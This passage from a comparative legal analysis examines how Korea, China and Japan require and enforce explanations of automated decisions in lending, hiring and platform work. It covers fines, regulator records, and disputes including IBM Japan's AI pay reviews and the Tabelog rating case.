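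The riders most wanted to know a rule. A platform could answer their question about refusals in one sentence, for example that a rider who declines five orders in an hour can't use the app for the next two hours. It wouldn't need to explain how the dispatch model works or give every rider an individual explanation. Riders might then refuse exactly four orders, but that would be within the platform's own rules, and it could lower the limit if this caused delays. Employers routinely tell staff how many late arrivals lead to a warning, and it's hard to see why riders should have to discover their limit by getting blocked.

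The question about pay is harder. If the software uses riders' past choices to set their offers, the platform should name this as a criterion; if not, a clear denial would be just as useful. Riders couldn't tell which is true from "availability, proximity, and other factors" or from a list with the route and the type of food.

Riders may also get no reason when a platform blocks or removes them. *플랫폼노동과 데이터 개방*, by 구교현 of the Rider Union, describes a rider who lost access to the company's KakaoTalk support channel, the only way to contact it about accidents or delivery problems. The block had lasted four months, and the company responded only after the union complained. This is a single case from an organisation that campaigns for riders, and it may predate Article 37-2. But it illustrates a practical problem with any right that depends on a request, because a platform can cut off the channel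 a rider would use to make one.

The same paper points out that riders often can't see the platform's records of when and how long they worked, and have to rely on old chat messages with managers as evidence. Without those records, a rider would find it difficult to check an explanation based on them, for example that the platform penalised the rider for long delays on Friday.

### What can published texts show in China and Japan?

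An entry in China's algorithm registry is good evidence that a company registered a particular algorithm and of how the company described it, but much weaker evidence of how the algorithm works, because a filing number isn't certification that the description is accurate.

The Korean assessments suggest a way to check a Chinese video app's entry, which is to compare the entry's description of how the app uses location or viewing history with the permissions the app requests and the settings it offers. This would reveal some omissions, but not errors in the description of how the software weighs the data. A delivery platform's entry would need a different test, such as asking couriers whether the factors listed fit the orders they get.

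Even an accurate entry would score only two or three of the five points. It would show that software makes the decisions and give the basic principles, and perhaps the order of the main factors if the company chose to include it. It couldn't give the reasons for individual decisions, and lenders and employers probably don't have to file their models.

In Japan, sellers on the largest platforms should at least be able to learn the main ranking factors. The software that employers use can be harder to explain. *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* (2026), an article in a Japanese labour journal, describes two kinds of AI hiring service. In one, an AI interviews applicants and evaluates their qualities from the conversation. In the other, software scores applicants by combining their information with the employer's past hiring decisions.

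These services seem to help employers spend less time on hiring, depend less on the views of individual recruiters and find applicants they would otherwise have missed. But according to the article, such analysis can attribute qualities to applicants that they weren't aware of and that nobody can be sure they have.

This limits what an applicant could do with an honest explanation. If the software rejected someone because it inferred from the interview that they lacked persistence, they couldn't use the APPI's right to correct facts, because there is no record of persistence to compare the inference with. They could only argue that the conclusion was unfair, preferably to a human reviewer. With the second kind of software, the honest explanation might be that the applicant resembled people the employer had rejected before. The applicant would then want to know whether those earlier decisions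 were sound, which the employer may never have checked.

The article also mentions services that search for applicants' secret social media accounts for employers. Rejected applicants are unlikely to ask about a search they don't know happened, so the employer would have to volunteer the information.

It is unclear whether Chinese and Japanese companies explain their decisions better or worse than BC Card, JOBDA and Uber do in Korea. The legal minimum isn't enough to tell, because some companies publish more than the law requires and others publish less. A fair ranking of the three countries would require comparing similar documents from each, for example from a lender, an employer and a delivery platform.

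### Do people who ask get an answer?

There is much less data on requests than on policies. The count of requests to Korean credit bureaus shows that some people ask, but not how many got a prompt answer or understood it. The PIPC's finding about unanswered emails is better evidence of how companies respond, but it concerns privacy enquiries in general, and a company might treat a formal request for an explanation more seriously.

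Seonok Lee reports that a Dutch union, the FNV, tried a different approach by running a small experiment with Uber drivers, and that those who refused three rides had to wait longer for the next one. Such an experiment can reveal a rule that a company hasn't disclosed or show that a published rule is wrong, but it can't show why the software treated a particular driver as it did. The drivers who take part also lose some income.

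The most informative study would make real requests and examine the replies. A Korean consumer group could recruit 200 people whom software had recently refused a loan or a job, and help each one ask for an explanation through the channel in the company's policy. It could then count how many received an answer in time and how many answers covered everything that PIPA requires. It should also compare the letters from each company. If applicants with very different records received the same text, the company would be sending a general explanation instead of explaining each decision.

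The group could then ask the volunteers what they would do next. An explanation is useful, even if it is only three sentences long, if the volunteer can name a specific step, such as sending proof of a repaid debt or waiting until March to reapply. The study would have to allow for companies that lawfully extend the deadline, and for volunteers probably being more persistent than most customers. If the volunteers received no answer, other people would be unlikely to get one.

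## How do regulators enforce these duties?

Regulators in Korea, China and Japan mostly act against companies that leak personal data or use it without permission. Published records show very few actions over automated decisions, and those few concern how companies used data or treated people in general. None clearly involves someone who asked for an explanation and didn't get one. The penalty for failing to give an explanation is small in Korea and potentially very large in China. Japan's privacy law has no such penalty.

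### What is the most a company could pay?

| Country | Law | Failure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | PIPA, Article 37-2 | Ignoring a request for an explanation without good reason | 30 million won |
| Korea | AI Basic Act | Not notifying users about high-impact or generative AI, or disobeying a corrective order | 30 million won, with most fines on hold until at least January 2027 |
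| China | PIPL, Article 24 | Not explaining a significant automated decision | 1 million yuan for refusing to correct the failure; 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover if it is serious |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Not telling users about an algorithm or how it works | 100,000 yuan |
| Japan | APPI | Not explaining an automated decision | None, because the APPI contains no such duty |
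| Japan | Platform transparency law | Disobeying an order to disclose, for example, why the platform dropped a seller | 1 million yen |

A fine of 30 million won is roughly US$20,000, not much more than a year's pay at Korea's minimum wage. A bank that ignored every request and saved one employee's salary by doing so could pay the fine and lose very little.

The maximum fine in China is hundreds of times higher, but it applies only in serious cases. According to Charles Chao Wang's *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World* (2025), a regulator can first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, the regulator can fine it up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, a provincial or national regulator can fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. It can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million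 yuan each and ban them from such posts for a time.

A lender that ignored a rejected borrower's request for an explanation could therefore wait for the regulator's order, send the explanation and probably pay nothing. The PIPL doesn't define a serious case. One unanswered request is unlikely to qualify, though a policy of ignoring every request might.

The much smaller fine in the rules on recommendation algorithms starts at 10,000 yuan, and again applies only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. It covers only conduct that no higher law penalises. If a platform's failure to explain a decision also breaks Article 24 of the PIPL, the regulator can impose the larger penalties. The smaller fine matters mainly for duties that the PIPL lacks, such as publishing an algorithm's basic principles, and would have little effect on a large video platform.

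### Do Korea's revenue-based penalties cover explanations?

Korea has two kinds of financial penalty for breaking PIPA: fixed fines, which have a ceiling in won, and surcharges, which depend on the company's revenue. For a large company, a surcharge can be thousands of times higher than a fixed fine. The 30 million won penalty for ignoring Article 37-2 is a fixed fine.

In KLRI's translation of the 2023 text, Article 64-2 allows surcharges of up to 3% of sales on nine grounds. They include processing data without a legal basis, using sensitive data without consent, sending data abroad unlawfully, and losing data because of poor security. Neither failing to explain a decision nor refusing to review one is on the list.

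The National Assembly raised the ceiling to 10% in February 2026, and the change took effect on 11 September. A commentary by the law firm Lee & Ko, Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*, lists three situations in which the higher ceiling applies:

- a company that has already paid a surcharge commits another violation within three years, deliberately or through gross negligence;
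- a violation of that kind affects at least 10 million people;
- a data breach happens because the company didn't comply with a corrective order.

The first two require a violation that is already a ground for a surcharge, and the third requires a breach. Lee & Ko don't mention any new grounds, so a failure to explain still seems to fall outside the surcharges. Suppose a card company with 12 million customers deliberately ignored every request for an explanation. It would meet the requirements for intent and number of people affected for the 10% ceiling, but its violation wouldn't be a ground for a surcharge, so it would face a fixed fine.

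Surcharges can be far larger than fines. In a December 2024 case, according to two lawyers at Shin & Kim, the PIPC imposed surcharges of about 9.2 billion won on insurers that had collected personal data without valid consent and used it for marketing. Some insurers had also kept the data of people who started to calculate a premium but never bought a policy. The fine for failing to delete such data after a year was 5.4 million won, about 1/1,700 of the surcharges.

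The surcharges could still indirectly encourage lenders to explain their decisions. If the PIPC investigated an unexplained refusal and found that the lender had scored the applicant with data it had no right to use, it could impose a surcharge for using the data. A lender that uses such data therefore has a reason to answer requests before anyone complains, but this incentive is much weaker for a lender that obtained all its data lawfully.

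The government is also rewarding companies for spending on data protection, and the rewards seem to favour security over explanations. According to *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"* (최, 2026), a company that can document such spending over the previous three business years may have the base amount of a surcharge cut by up to 40%. A PIPC official listed extra encryption, regular internal checks and incident-response drills as examples of what counts. Staff who answer requests for explanations might also count as part of a good management system, but spending on encryption is a safer way to get the reduction.

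One part of the 2026 amendment may help more, because it makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting people's rights as well as securing their data, and for providing enough staff and money to do both. A privacy officer who lacks the budget to answer requests now has a stronger case for getting one.

### What has the PIPC done about automated decisions?

Three searches of Korean-language news and websites found no PIPC case about automated decisions or AI hiring since Article 37-2 took effect in March 2024. The searches didn't cover the commission's database of decisions, so there may be a case the press didn't report. The PIPC's English website lists ten announcements from July to September 2025. Their titles mention a data breach at SK Telecom, generative AI, voice phishing and an examination of five major apps, but not automated decisions.

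Besides imposing fines, the PIPC can recommend improvements, order a company to correct a violation, refer suspected crimes to investigators and recommend discipline for the people responsible, including executives. It can also publish its actions or order the company to do so. Publicity about ignoring rejected applicants could easily cost a bank or a well-known employer more than 30 million won.

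The most relevant action so far came in September 2026, when the PIPC recommended that five companies improve how they handle enquiries about exercising privacy rights, as the journalist 전연주 reported. The PIPC was following up on companies that had done badly in its 2025 assessment of privacy policies. It found that Wrtn, a Korean AI company, hadn't replied to such enquiries, while Tesla Korea had replied to Korean users in English and DeepSeek in Chinese.

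Nothing suggests that these enquiries were about automated decisions, but the PIPC was checking how requests were handled, and it could run the same check on lenders, employers and delivery platforms. 박 (2026) reports in *이력서·연봉 정보 쌓인 HR 플랫폼, 개인정보 관리 시험대 올랐다* that hiring platforms are already in the 2026 round of privacy-policy assessments, and links the scrutiny to repeated data leaks and worries about data going abroad.

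#### Why data leaks come first

Data leaks take up much of the PIPC's attention. 안세준 reported that leak reports up to October were already more than double the total for 2025, according to commission figures presented at a December press conference held by its chair, Song Kyung-hee. The PIPC will get more investigators early next year, and Song wants to shorten its investigations.

Regulators can take more than two years to act, which is longer than a suspended courier can wait for action on a complaint. NewsTomato's *개보위, 개인정보 유출 HD현대 계열사에 과징금* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into the systems of two HD Hyundai companies around March 2024, exposing the data of 9,503 employees and contractors' staff. The PIPC imposed penalties totalling 78.3 million won on the companies in August 2026, nearly two and a half years later.

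Companies must also report larger or more serious data leaks to the PIPC and notify the people affected. They do not have to report that their software turned people down without an explanation, so the PIPC has no particular reason to investigate unless those people complain.

The 2026 amendment widens this difference. Companies that leak data must now tell people how to claim compensation and use dispute procedures, but a company that uses software to refuse a loan still doesn't have to tell the applicant in the refusal that they can ask for an explanation. Adding that sentence would cost almost nothing and would probably improve enforcement more than a higher fine.

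### When could the AI Basic Act lead to a fine?

The grace period for Korea's AI Basic Act runs for at least a year from 22 January 2026, when the Act took effect. Until it ends, the Ministry of Science and ICT plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of people's rights. The ministry is unlikely to treat an unexplained rejection as one of these cases, even if the applicant feels that it violates their rights.

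Even after the grace period, a company won't face an immediate fine for lacking an explanation plan for its high-impact AI. The Act allows fines for not notifying users, for not appointing a required representative in Korea, and for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. If a plan were missing, the ministry would first have to investigate and order the company to produce one, and could fine the company only if it didn't comply.

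This sequence is reasonable for a new law that many companies find hard to interpret. But it gives them little reason to write a good plan before the ministry asks. It is also unlikely to help someone who was rejected this year, because the ministry could order the company to fix its plan without making it reopen old decisions.

### What have Chinese regulators punished?

The best figures on China come from Wang, who collected published penalties for violations of online data protection law up to the end of 2023. The CAC and local agencies, mostly the police, imposed penalties in 51 cases, with warnings in 48 and fines in three.

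The three fines were 8.026 billion yuan for the ride-hailing company DiDi, 50 million yuan for the academic database CNKI, and 30,000 yuan for an individual who ran a website. Wang also sorts the violations into categories, including poor security, undisclosed rules on data collection, and collecting data without consent, but none is about automated decisions.

The DiDi case came closest to penalising a company for not explaining an automated decision. Among other things, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) found that DiDi had analysed passengers' travel intentions, a form of profiling, without clearly telling them. It also fined DiDi's chairman and president 1 million yuan each. But the CAC faulted DiDi for doing the analysis secretly, not for failing to explain a result to a passenger, and the case also involved national security. A lender that sends vague refusal letters therefore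 needn't expect similar treatment.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology polices apps separately, by publishing lists of those that break the rules and ordering their developers to fix them. Wang found 1,233 cases from 2019 to 2024, involving 1,516 violations. Six of these violations, or 0.4%, involved illegally using personal data for automated decisions, while 949 involved illegally collecting data. Testing whether an app reads a phone's contacts without permission is much easier than testing whether a scoring model treats people fairly, which may explain part of the difference.

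All but two of the 51 cases came from Shenzhen or Jiangsu province, and Wang thinks other provinces may not publish theirs. The cases also predate the campaigns on algorithms. Even in this limited sample, the large companies that make the most automated decisions rarely appear. Wang attributes this to the companies' influence on local governments, which is plausible, but large companies can also afford better lawyers and may break the rules less often.

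### What did the algorithm campaigns change?

From 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the CAC and three other government departments ran a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. Companies had to inspect their own algorithms first, and local officials then checked the results. The targets included feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content, manipulated lists of trending topics, unfair price differences between customers, and delivery times so short that couriers break traffic rules.

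For couriers, the campaign was a step towards explanations. It called on platforms to publish in detail how they estimate delivery times, calculate pay and plan routes, and to set up a proper channel for workers' appeals. A courier who could see these rules could check whether the pay for a trip looked right, which the Korean riders in Seonok Lee's study could not do.

These explanations are general, though. The campaign didn't require platforms to tell each suspended courier why the software had suspended them, and it seems to have been aimed mainly at changing how platforms behave. The same is true of the CAC's later "negative list" of things that delivery algorithms mustn't do. Such a list can protect couriers who have never heard of Article 24, but it doesn't give them the reasons for decisions about them.

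Changing companies' general conduct may well be a better use of a regulator's time than enforcing individual explanations. If a platform allows 25 minutes for a trip that safely takes 35, it makes far more sense for the platform to allow 35 than to explain the limit to a million couriers one by one. No courier then has to complain, risk annoying the platform or prove anything.

But campaigns depend on what officials choose to look for. This one covered apps that the public uses every day and that had already attracted criticism. It didn't focus on banks' credit models or employers' screening software, which rarely cause a public outcry because people have little idea what is happening. It also lasted less than three months, so a platform could relax its time limits in January and tighten them again in the summer unless officials came back to check.

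A campaign can't find individual mistakes either. A platform with an excellent published policy will still sometimes suspend a courier because of a faulty GPS record. The right to an individual explanation is more useful to that courier than a campaign, but there is no sign in Wang's figures or the campaign's design that Chinese regulators have put much effort into enforcing it.

### What can Japan's regulator do?

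Japan's PPC usually starts with its milder powers, which are to ask a company for information, inspect its premises and give it guidance. If the company has broken certain duties under the APPI, the PPC can recommend that it stop. If the company ignores the recommendation without good reason and people's important interests are at risk, the PPC can issue an order. In urgent cases, it can issue one without a recommendation. If the company disobeys an order, the PPC can name it publicly, and a court can then fine it up to 100 million yen.

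The PPC could therefore act if a lender wouldn't give a rejected loan applicant a copy of their data or correct a mistake in it, but not if the lender wouldn't explain the rejection.

The PPC's best-known profiling case is from 2019. Recruit Career, which ran the job site Rikunabi, used students' browsing records to predict how likely they were to turn down a job offer, and sold the predictions to employers. The PPC issued recommendations to the company that August and December, and gave guidance to employers that had bought the predictions. The main violation was passing on students' data without valid consent, so the students would have had far fewer legal grounds for complaint if the company had obtained consent properly.

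#### Will the new administrative fines cover automated decisions?

Japan's 2026 amendment introduces administrative fines, which aren't in force yet. In its policy for the amendment, the PPC aimed them at serious violations involving large amounts of personal data and a financial motive, with the size of the fine based on what the company gained. PwC Legal Japan counts the fines among the three parts of the amendment that it considers particularly important for companies.

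They can't apply to a failure to explain, but they might apply to some of the conduct behind an automated decision. A company that sold job applicants' scores without the necessary consent, as in the Rikunabi case, could plausibly have to give up what it earned from the sales. A bank that lawfully used its own customers' data to refuse loans wouldn't have to pay anything, even if its reasons were poor.

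Basing the fine on the company's gain makes sense for illegal sales of data, where the gain is the sale price. Even if Japan introduced a right to an explanation, this method would work badly for it, because a lender that ignores a request saves perhaps half an hour of an employee's time and the fine would be trivial. Japan would need a fixed fine, or a penalty for ignoring many requests.

Japan's platform transparency law requires reasons in some cases. The economy ministry can recommend that a platform comply, publicise the recommendation and finally order compliance. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is 1 million yen, about 0.0003% of the annual sales that bring an online mall under the law. Publicity is clearly the stronger threat, and Amazon and Rakuten presumably also want to stay on good terms with the ministry.

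### Why do so few people complain?

A regulator that relies on complaints about missing explanations may receive few, because many people don't know that software made the decision. In Britain, focus groups run by the privacy regulator, the ICO, suggested that jobseekers don't always know how employers use AI and automation in hiring (ICO, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026).

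Employers don't always know either. The UK regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 of them, and Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) lists as a key finding that many don't recognise when they are using automated decisions. An employer might think of its software as a filter that saves recruiters time, and not notice that nobody reads the applications it filters out. If a rejected applicant asked, the employer could mistakenly reply that a human had made the decision.

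The findings come from a different legal system, but employers in Korea could easily make the same mistake, since the Korean test also depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision.

People who do know may still decide that complaining isn't worth it. A fine goes to the state, not to the person who complained. A refused borrower can expect at most an explanation from the regulator, possibly months later, when they may already have borrowed elsewhere. It is rational to spend the time applying to another lender instead. Yet if a lender fails to give 10,000 people an explanation, the total harm may be large even though each of them has lost too little to pursue it. Only someone who looks at all the cases together, such as a regulator or a consumer group, has a good reason to act.

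Violations are also hard to prove, because the evidence about an automated decision normally stays inside the company, in records of what the software produced and what the staff did with it. When a company leaks data, by contrast, evidence often turns up outside it, for example when a hacker offers the data for sale. A job applicant can't see how long a recruiter spent on their file, but an inspector could ask for the log.

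Even inspectors can't check records that a company has destroyed. Korean police suspect that the telecoms company KT deliberately discarded servers after a hack. Song said the PIPC has the budget to reward people who report that a company has hidden a leak or destroyed evidence, and is working with the National Assembly on the legal basis. Extending the rewards to automated decisions would be worthwhile, because the employees who are supposed to review the software's results know best whether those reviews happen.

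The PIPC could also look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. PIPA already requires it to report to the National Assembly every year on violations of people's rights and how those violations were handled. If the largest lenders, employers and platforms had to tell the commission how many decisions their software made, how many people asked for an explanation and how many got one on time, it would know where to inspect first. If a lender refused 50,000 applicants and received only three requests, it is more likely that the lender hid the request form than that almost no one wanted an explanation.

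## What happens when people contest a decision in court or through a union?

People in East Asia seem to have learned more about companies' software through labour and competition disputes than through privacy lawsuits, though few cases are known. Some have won without learning much. For example, a Chinese court ordered a platform to reverse a decision because the platform couldn't explain it, but didn't order it to provide an explanation.

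| Dispute | Legal basis | What the company had to reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: a post flagged as AI-generated | Contract | An explanation, which it couldn't give | The user won |
| Guangzhou: data from a hotel booking | PIPL | Nothing further | The customer won |
| Tokyo: AI in IBM Japan's pay reviews | Collective bargaining | All the factors, and the AI's proposals in disputed cases | Settlement |
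| Tokyo: restaurant scores on Tabelog | Competition | Part of the algorithm, during the lawsuit | The company won on appeal |
| Korea: a ride-hailing driver's job | Employment | Nothing about the algorithm | The driver won |

### The post that software took for AI writing

Tang, a user of a Chinese online platform, posted about 200 words on holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform classified the text as AI-generated. Its rules require users to label such content, so it hid the post and banned Tang for a day. Tang complained to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract, asking the court to make the platform restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

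In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court, which handles online disputes, published the case as one of a set of eight on AI. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the court accepted that the platform could check for unlabelled AI content. A user who denies using AI should normally offer some initial evidence, such as a manuscript or source file, but Tang had written the text on the spot and had none. The court held that the platform had to provide reasonable evidence or an explanation, because it controlled the detection tool and judged the results.

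The platform submitted details of its algorithm filing, but the court couldn't confirm that they were relevant to the dispute. In its manual review, the platform required text to show strongly human emotional characteristics, a standard the court found unscientific and unconvincing. People can write about driving lessons without much emotion. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

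A company can therefore comply with China's filing rules and still be unable to justify a particular result. Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer has no sound way to decide.

Tang apparently never found out why the software had flagged the text, but did get the decision reversed, which an explanation alone might not have achieved. The same approach would suit a courier suspended for suspected fraud, who also has a contract with the platform and may have no way to prove their innocence. It would help a refused borrower much less, because the lender usually hasn't promised them a loan.

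The court's summary doesn't mention Article 24 of the PIPL. Relying on contract law probably made the case easier for Tang, who didn't have to show that a hidden post and a one-day ban had a "major influence" on their rights and interests. But as a result, the case doesn't settle what an explanation under Article 24 must contain. Its authority is also limited, because Chinese courts publish such cases as guidance for other courts, not as binding precedents, and the Supreme People's Court had endorsed two of the eight cases, but not this one.

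### Must people ask the company before they sue?

Under Article 50 of the PIPL, people can sue if a company rejects their request to exercise their rights. The Guangzhou Internet Court had to decide whether they must always make a request before suing.

In 2022, a customer booked a hotel in Myanmar through a French hotel group's app and ticked a box to accept a privacy policy of nearly 20,000 words. The policy allowed the group to send customers' data to recipients around the world. The customer sued. According to Morgan Lewis' *Chinese Court Concluded Landmark Case on Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information* (2024), the defendants argued that the customer should have approached them first and gone to court only if they refused.

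The court disagreed, because the case concerned the rights to be informed and to decide about one's data, which it regarded as core rights that people can take straight to court. It treated other rights, such as the rights to see, copy and correct data and to receive an explanation, as ways to protect the core ones. Mayer Brown's *Guangzhou Internet Court issues the first decision on cross-border transfer* (2024) adds that people who sue over access or deletion have to prove that they couldn't exercise the right, so they should ask the company first.

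The customer won because the group had shared the data for marketing without separate consent. The court ordered the group to apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan (about US$2,800), and told both the group and its Chinese affiliate to delete the data.

A refused borrower who wants an explanation should therefore ask the lender first and keep a copy of the request. The Guangzhou case didn't involve an automated decision, and the court may have been thinking of the Article 48 right to have a company explain its data-handling rules. But the reasoning also fits Article 24, since a lender can hardly have refused to explain a decision before anyone asked. The rule is also sensible because some companies will answer the request.

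This route works less well if the lender doesn't reply. Article 24 sets no deadline, so the borrower can't be sure when silence counts as a refusal. They could instead go straight to court and claim that the lender never properly told them how it would use their data. But they might win an apology and some money and still not know why they didn't get the loan.

### Suing a public body in China

In 2026, Wang Xixin noted a lack of lawsuits over automated administrative decisions in China, even though authorities there use automation. Wang cites studies of automated decision-making in public health, policing, the courts and financial regulation, but nobody has systematically measured how common it is.

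In the Henan health-code affair, the demotions followed online protests, not a lawsuit. Anyone suing over a red code would also have had to work out who could explain it. Local governments mostly outsourced the development of health codes to private companies, and Alibaba and Tencent helped to design and run them. If an ordinary software error had turned a code red, the person might have faced officials who didn't understand the system and a company that could say it hadn't restricted anyone's movements. German borrowers had much the same problem with SCHUFA and its clients.

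### How did a union get IBM Japan to disclose its AI's proposals?

In August 2019, IBM Japan announced that it had introduced its own AI, Watson, into pay reviews. JMITU, a union for workers in manufacturing and information technology, asked in collective bargaining which factors the AI used and what recommendations it gave managers. IBM Japan refused to disclose this. In April 2020 the union filed a complaint of bad-faith bargaining with Tokyo's labour relations commission, a public body that handles unfair labour practices.

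The union argued that employees couldn't improve without knowing why they had received a low rating, and that managers would defer to the software. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a supervisor once told a union member that "Watson wanted to give you a raise, so we gave you one". IBM Japan said that Watson only supported managers in their evaluations.

In a Korean claim under PIPA, that position might have defeated the employees, because the law covers only fully automated decisions. It mattered much less in collective bargaining, where the union was entitled to bargain over pay whether a manager or a program had calculated it.

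The two sides settled on 1 August 2024. Under the terms in JMITU's statement on the settlement (2024), IBM Japan agreed to:

- give the union the names of all the factors that the AI considers in pay reviews;
- explain how these factors relate to the criteria in its pay rules;
- disclose what the AI proposed, as far as necessary, if the union questions a member's pay for a specific reason such as a pay cut, no raise or a low rating;
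- negotiate in good faith if further questions arise about how the AI evaluates pay.

The text of the settlement also requires the company to explain the AI's proposal sincerely and in concrete terms.

This combines a general explanation with an individual one. It could also show how much the manager contributed. If the AI proposed a 3% raise for an employee who got nothing, the employee should ask the manager why. If the AI proposed no raise and the manager agreed within a minute, the employee has more reason to question the factors the AI used. Few of the explanations privacy law requires would let someone tell these situations apart.

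The settlement has limits, though. The company has to name the factors but not their weights, and employees have to go through the union to learn what the AI proposed for them. JMITU sees the next task as making sure that the AI's evaluations, including their basis, criteria and algorithm, are sound and fair. The process was also slow, and during it IBM Japan spun off part of its business as Kyndryl Japan. Some of the union's members moved to the new company, which doesn't use AI in pay reviews.

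The commission never ruled on whether the company had to disclose this information, so other employers can argue that they don't have to. IBM Japan confirmed the settlement but wouldn't explain what had led it to disclose, according to HRD's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation*. Despite that headline, nobody ordered the disclosure. IBM Japan may have expected to lose, because a few months earlier, in a case that didn't involve AI, the same commission had ordered it to explain why it paid re-employed workers over 60 only 170,000 yen a month for the same work as before, as Japan Press Weekly reported in *IBM Japan's refusal to explain unfairly-low wages for over 60-year-old workers* (2024).

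### What did a restaurant chain learn about its scores?

The restaurant review site Tabelog scores restaurants out of five. In May 2019 its operator, Kakaku.com, changed how it calculates the scores. The scores of 21 restaurants in KollaBo, a Korean barbecue chain, fell by an average of 0.2 points, according to Jones Day's *Algorithm Change Violates Japanese Antitrust Law* (2022). The chain's owner, Hanryumura, sued a year later, saying it had lost customers. It asked for about 639 million yen and an order to stop Tabelog from marking down chains.

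Hanryumura relied on competition law, which forbids a company from abusing a superior bargaining position over a business that depends on it. The Tokyo District Court asked the Japan Fair Trade Commission for its opinion, and the commission accepted that the scores were part of a business transaction, according to a chronology from SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre. In June 2022 the court awarded the chain 38.4 million yen. It refused to ban the algorithm because consumers would take the change into account and the effect on sales might not last, The Japan Times (2022) reported.

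Lawyers and journalists paid as much attention to the disclosure as to the damages. Ito (2022), a partner at the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, warned platforms that they might have to disclose their algorithms in court. MLex's *Japan court decision on ranking algorithm pushes digital-platform ball forward* discussed what would happen if courts demanded to see "top-secret platform algorithms".

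The Tokyo High Court's January 2024 judgment, available from Courts of Japan, describes a more limited disclosure. During the first trial, Kakaku.com revealed only what it thought wouldn't harm its defence: an adjustment that lowered chains' scores and a change in certain reviewers' influence. After losing, it added that it had introduced a new scoring method at the same time, and had adjusted the chains' scores because it expected the method to cause problems.

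Hanryumura called this bad faith and doubted that the new method existed. The High Court believed Kakaku.com and held that a defendant may choose what to reveal in its own defence. It also thought restaurants would manipulate their scores if they knew the whole algorithm.

Other restaurants learned even less, because most of the details are blacked out in the published judgment. The visible text does show that Tabelog counted two or more restaurants with the same name and operator as a chain, and that the adjustment did not apply to family restaurants and fast-food outlets.

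The High Court overturned the damages award. It agreed that Kakaku.com had a superior position and had used it to the chain's disadvantage. But it found that the change was a reasonable way to keep scores in line with consumers' impressions, and that the evidence didn't show how KollaBo's losses compared with those of competing independent restaurants. Particle.news' *Japan's Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform's Win* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the chain's appeal.

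The High Court also held that restaurants have no right to object to their scores, and that Tabelog didn't have to warn them about the change. It reasoned that restaurants might take countermeasures if they knew in advance. This is a good argument for not disclosing how the site detects fake reviews, but a much weaker one for not disclosing the adjustment to chains, because KollaBo could have done little to avoid it except rename its restaurants.

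The judgment leaves restaurants one possible claim. If scores have a large and direct effect on where people eat, a restaurant may have a legally protected interest in its score. A site could then be liable if it sharply lowered the score for an improper reason, such as helping a competitor, or made an unnecessary or unreasonable change to its algorithm. But the restaurant would need to know how and why the site changed the algorithm, and the same judgment lets the site keep most of that secret.

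Hanryumura had to sue to establish that Tabelog treats chains differently. Advance disclosure would have been much cheaper for everyone. NLI Research Institute (2022) points out that ranking disclosures under Japan's platform transparency law are for consumers as well as businesses. If the government extended the law to review sites, Tabelog might have to disclose its treatment of chains in one sentence.

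### What have Korean disputes revealed?

In 2019, a driver for Tada, a Korean ride-hailing service, lost his job when the service cut its workforce. He claimed unfair dismissal, which only employees can do. In July 2024, Korea's Supreme Court held that he was an employee. It said that courts should consider how a platform's algorithm distributes work and shapes the way people do it.

The driver only had to show that the company used the app to direct his work, which drivers can see for themselves. He didn't need to know how the algorithm assigned drivers to passengers, so this argument is more practical than one about whether the algorithm is fair.

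Employee status can also bring a right to reasons. Korean employers generally have to give written reasons for dismissing an employee, and the dismissal is invalid if they don't. If a delivery rider were an employee, a platform that permanently closed their account without giving reasons could have to take them back, which is a much stronger threat than PIPA's small fine for ignoring a request.

Many riders would find it hard to get that far, because they can often choose when to log on, which makes them look more self-employed than Tada's drivers, who worked scheduled shifts. Being blocked for a few hours also isn't a dismissal. The rider whose support channel a company had blocked got a response through the Rider Union, without a ruling on employment status.

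Competition law has had a mixed record in Korea too. In January 2021 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined the search company Naver 26.6 billion won after finding that it had changed its ranking of product search results between 2012 and 2020. Naver later won at the Supreme Court, according to IFLR's *South Korea*, an article sponsored by the law firm Kim & Chang. Sellers still learned about changes they would have struggled to discover themselves, but an individual seller couldn't learn from the finding why a particular product had dropped in the rankings.

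### Does labour and competition law work better than privacy law?

In these disputes, IBM Japan agreed to reveal more about individual results than PIPA clearly requires, and Tabelog's operator revealed an adjustment it hadn't told restaurants about. The Guangzhou customer won under privacy law, but the remedy was an apology, money and deletion.

One reason is that the claimants had enough at stake to persist. A union represents many employees who will face the same software again next year, so four years of proceedings can be worthwhile. Hanryumura was claiming hundreds of millions of yen, whereas a refused borrower has only one loan at stake. Labour and competition law also apply whether or not a human took part in the decision, so companies can't use the easiest defence they have under PIPA.

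But the comparison is somewhat unfair to privacy law, because IBM's employees had no right to an explanation under the APPI, and Korea's Article 37-2 took effect only after most of these disputes had begun.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how often a right works, because people who get a satisfactory answer don't sue. If just 1% of the roughly 36,000 requests to Korean credit bureaus led to a useful answer, about 360 people would have received one, probably more than have received an individual explanation through all of these disputes. Privacy law may well produce many brief explanations, while labour and competition law occasionally produce a detailed one.

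Collective bargaining also can't replace a right that anyone can use. A bank's union can negotiate over software that evaluates employees, but not over software that evaluates borrowers. Job applicants are in a similar position, because most people rejected by hiring software will never join the employer's union.

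## Do these duties affect the release of frontier models?

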